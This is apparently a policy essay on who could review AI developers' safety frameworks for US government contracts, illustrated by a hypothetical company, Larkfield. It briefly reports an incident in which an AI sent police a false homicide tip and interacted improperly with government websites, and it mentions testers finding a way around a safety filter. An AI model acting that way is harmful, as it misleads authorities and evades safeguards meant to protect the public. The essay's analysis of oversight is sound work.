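Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder still. The developer may be a foreign company that has never dealt with the US government, and it can't control what Fernhill does with its copy. A reviewer could test the model and Fernhill's added safeguards, but might have no way to find out whether the developer had followed its own framework. The agency would then have to decide whether that evidence was enough to let the model answer letters, and it should probably demand more before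 connecting the same model to a dam.

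## How could the three share the work?

The three bodies could split the review according to their strengths. Agencies have the power to act, CAISI has experts, and private assessors could expand with demand. But splitting the review would make each body rely on the others' work.

### Five functions

A review divides into five functions:

- writing the criteria, such as a rule that "tested" means the safeguards passed
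- examining the evidence, which at Larkfield means finding the dates in its records
- deciding whether the findings are bad enough for Larkfield to fail
- checking the examiner's work
- acting on a failure, for example by suspending the model

The table shows who would perform them under four arrangements. The FFRDC plan and the industry body were proposed for testing models, so either would need changes before it could review safety frameworks.

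| | FFRDC plan | CAISI with private assessors | Industry self-regulatory body | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security | CAISI | The industry body, subject to a federal agency's veto | Each company |
| Examines the evidence | An FFRDC | An accredited assessor | The industry body | An internal team and an outside auditor hired by the company |
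| Decides | The NSA's director | The contracting officer | The industry body, with an appeal to the agency and then the courts | A committee of the company's board |
| Checks the examiner | The Pentagon, as sponsor | CAISI, on a sample of reports | The federal agency | No public body |
| Acts on a failure | Nobody, since developers take part voluntarily | The contracting officer | The industry body, once membership is compulsory | The company |

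The Accord is the least useful to a government buyer. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that it provides for no public authority to receive the audit reports or impose sanctions.

### FFRDCs examine and agencies decide

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA judges models against benchmarks it helped to write. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) to do the testing. These are private non-profits that work mainly for the government, and the candidates include centres run by MITRE, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* sets out the procedure:

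1. The departments named in the order write the benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Pentagon assigns the job to an FFRDC, and the developer gives the FFRDC access.
3. The FFRDC tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs.
4. It reports to its sponsor that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or that the result is undetermined.
5. The NSA's director makes the final decision.

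The main argument for FFRDCs is that developers don't pay them. An FFRDC's agreement with the government restricts its outside work, so it wouldn't lose a client by criticising Larkfield. FFRDCs also have secure facilities and cleared staff. As in FedRAMP, a government official would still make the decision.

The Federation suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, with 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. After the first year, that is very roughly $700,000 to $3.3 million per evaluation, in the same range as a serious private audit. The Federation estimates that the work would take 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress lets the Pentagon assign to FFRDCs each year, though it calls this estimate "very general and hypothetical".

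To review frameworks, an FFRDC would examine Larkfield's records as well as its model, and a contracting officer would take the place of the NSA's director. The FFRDC would probably have to hire people with audit experience.

However, an FFRDC that doesn't depend on Larkfield still depends on its sponsor. The Pentagon, which also buys AI and oversees the NSA, would sponsor all the centres in this plan. If one of these centres had been reviewing Anthropic's framework during the dispute over Claude, it would have been judging a company that its main funder had just excluded.

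The Federation replies that the centres have no stake in the verdict and that an outside team's written record is better than leaving everything to the office that decides. The second point is more convincing, because an FFRDC may well want to please the department that assigns its work. A different sponsor would help, and a separate Federation of American Scientists proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, calls for a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department, which has no military reason to want a model's safeguards switched off.

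### CAISI writes the criteria and re-checks a sample

The Federation of American Scientists passed over CAISI partly because it might not have the staff to test enough models within the order's 30-day limit. CAISI would need far fewer people if it only wrote the criteria and re-checked some of the private assessors' work.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that no money from AI companies should influence the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", which is a good reason for a publicly funded body to write the criteria. They don't propose CAISI for that role, but Congress funds it, so it would qualify as long as it took no industry fees.

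Re-checks would give assessors a reason to be careful, as they did in Gujarat. Suppose assessors review twelve developers a year and CAISI picks three of the reviews at random to re-check, at $500,000 each. That would cost $1.5 million, or 15% of CAISI's present budget. An assessor that did four of the twelve reviews would have about a 75% chance of having at least one re-checked.

But a re-check catches only the assessor's mistakes, not a flaw in CAISI's own criteria. The White House could also press CAISI to write the criteria to suit a favored company.

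CAISI could reduce both dangers by publishing its draft criteria, with reasons, and inviting outsiders to criticize them, though it would have to start publishing again. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend stating that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence, and revising the methods regularly. A contracting officer who knew that the criterion for cyber thresholds was a first attempt could pass Larkfield for one year instead of five.

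### An industry self-regulatory body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but taking part would later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in September it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

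Hassabis argues that the body would need a lot of money, mostly from industry, to attract the best people and pay for computing power. CAISI's budget suggests he is right that relying on Congress is difficult. FINRA also examines how its members behave, which is closer to an adherence review than the model tests Hassabis describes are.

The obvious danger is that developers would pay for, and help run, the body that judges them. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis because they charged the companies they rated. The chief executive of Cohere has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere's framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined, so the company may have its own reasons for disliking strict rules. But a small developer can reasonably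 fear rules that only large ones can afford to follow. A government buyer has the opposite worry, that the large developers will agree on thresholds that inconvenience none of them.

FINRA addresses this by having more public governors than industry ones, though Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public members' interests can drift too. They would go further and split the work. Neutral funders would pay for the standards, industry would pay for shared testing tools, and organisations with a record of serving the public, such as the research institute RAND, would do the evaluations. Developers would have to commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. This would address much of the problem but leave little self-regulation.

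Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because its staff enforce federal law without being appointed as the Constitution requires of federal officers. His organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made this argument in a court case. If the courts accepted it, an AI body with the same powers would be vulnerable to the same challenge.

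A contract could probably avoid the problem. Larkfield would agree to the review as a condition of the sale, the industry body would report its findings, and a contracting officer would decide what to do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei instead wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release from its first day. Such an agency would avoid Morgan's objection but would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

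### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration may choose among these ideas early in 2027. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day countdown. Its recommendations are therefore due around 12 February.

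The task force's report to the President is to cover subjects including standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force has also asked the President's science advisers to study "model control and accountability". Either the report or the study could cover outside review.

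Clayton seems open to a large role for industry. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let developers set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton, a former SEC chair, has pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the companies they oversaw (El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*).

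So far the task force's work on outside review has mostly concerned the Accord. Clayton told CNBC that the task force's first meeting set out "a protocol and path for making sure those Accords are implemented", as quoted in RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Officials have since set dates for some of the steps, but a committee of each company's own board will review that company's compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

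The task force has been tougher about incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and had interacted improperly with government websites. The task force responded that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). But in its charter it reportedly proposes to examine whether the law should require developers to report security breaches, so officials may not be sure that the law already does.

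None of these accounts mentions making a safety framework a condition of federal contracts, or says who should review one.

### Where a hand-off can fail

An official who wants Larkfield's model may look only for the word "pass" in the assessor's report. A hurried official could also treat the FFRDC plan's third verdict, "undetermined", as good news, so the contract should say that an undetermined result is not a pass. The contracting officer should also have to write a short answer to each problem the assessor raised. That takes an afternoon, and an inspector general can check later whether the officer did it.

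**Each body thinks another one checked.** Suppose the assessor confirms that Larkfield tested the safeguards on its public model, and CAISI confirms what that model can do without them. The military uses a third version, with some safeguards off. The assessor assumes that CAISI tested it because military models are the government's responsibility, while CAISI assumes that the assessor covered everything Larkfield sells. Both reports could be accurate even though nobody had reviewed the most dangerous version. A list of every version, with one named organisation responsible for reviewing each, would prevent this. The contracting officer is the natural choice to take responsibility for the list.

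**The reviewer can't compel a remedy.** CAISI or an assessor could prove that Larkfield released its model too early but couldn't stop Larkfield from doing it again. The contract can give the officer a deadline, say ten working days, to order a fix, suspend the model or explain in writing why neither is necessary. Without a deadline, the officer could leave the report unanswered until the next model came out.

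**The agency waives the failure.** An agency should sometimes do this. If hackers were attacking a dam's control system and Larkfield's model was the best tool for stopping them, refusing to use it because of a late safeguard test could be more dangerous than using it. The Pentagon's CMMC rule already lets senior acquisition officials waive the certification requirement in limited circumstances.

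Every office with a deadline thinks its need is urgent, so an official from outside the office that wants the model should approve any waiver. The waiver should cover a fixed period and a named use, and require extra precautions such as keeping the model off other networks. It should also leave the failed verdict in place. Otherwise Larkfield could show its next customer a clean record that it got only because another office urgently needed its model.

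### A disputed finding at Larkfield

Suppose the government adopts the arrangement in which CAISI writes the criteria and accredited assessors examine the evidence. As before, Larkfield's model reaches the dam operator on 16 March, but the safeguard tests don't end until 20 March. The case might go like this:

1. **Submission.** In January, Larkfield sends its framework to GSA, whose contracting officer checks that nothing is missing. CAISI advises that "tested" is too weak, and Larkfield changes it to "tested and found effective". The contract binds Larkfield to that version.
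2. **Examination.** In May, GSA chooses an accredited assessor, who reads Larkfield's records. The assessor reports that the release came four days before the tests ended and that testers had found a way around one filter.
3. **Reply.** Larkfield sees a draft and disputes it. It says that the dam operator received a trial copy, which wasn't a "release", and that the tests that mattered had ended on 13 March.
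4. **Re-check.** CAISI's criteria define a release as the first delivery to any customer, so Larkfield loses the first argument. CAISI then looks at the 13 March tests and finds that Larkfield ran them on an earlier version of the model.
5. **Decision.** GSA's contracting officer reads both reports and Larkfield's reply, and finds in writing that Larkfield broke its contract. Larkfield has 30 days to fix the filter and repeat the tests.
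6. **Use.** The dam operator suspends the model. The benefits agency keeps using it to draft letters, which its staff check. The military buys under its own contract, so its own officer has to decide, using the same evidence. The officer asks for a 60-day waiver for one team of specialists.

If Larkfield fixes the filter in time, it keeps the contract, but the breach stays on its record. If it doesn't, the officer can terminate the contract for cause.

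Larkfield can then appeal the contracting officer's final decision under the Contract Disputes Act. It has 90 days to go to a board of contract appeals, or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The model can stay suspended in the meantime, because GSA's AI clause allows suspension at any time. If Larkfield won, the termination would normally become a termination for the government's convenience, so Larkfield wouldn't get the contract back.

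The board or court would look at the facts afresh, so the sealed copy of Larkfield's logs could decide the case. Judges can easily check the order of events on 16 and 20 March, but they would find it much harder to decide whether a cyber threshold was too high. The government should therefore settle any argument about the threshold in January, when it can still refuse to buy.
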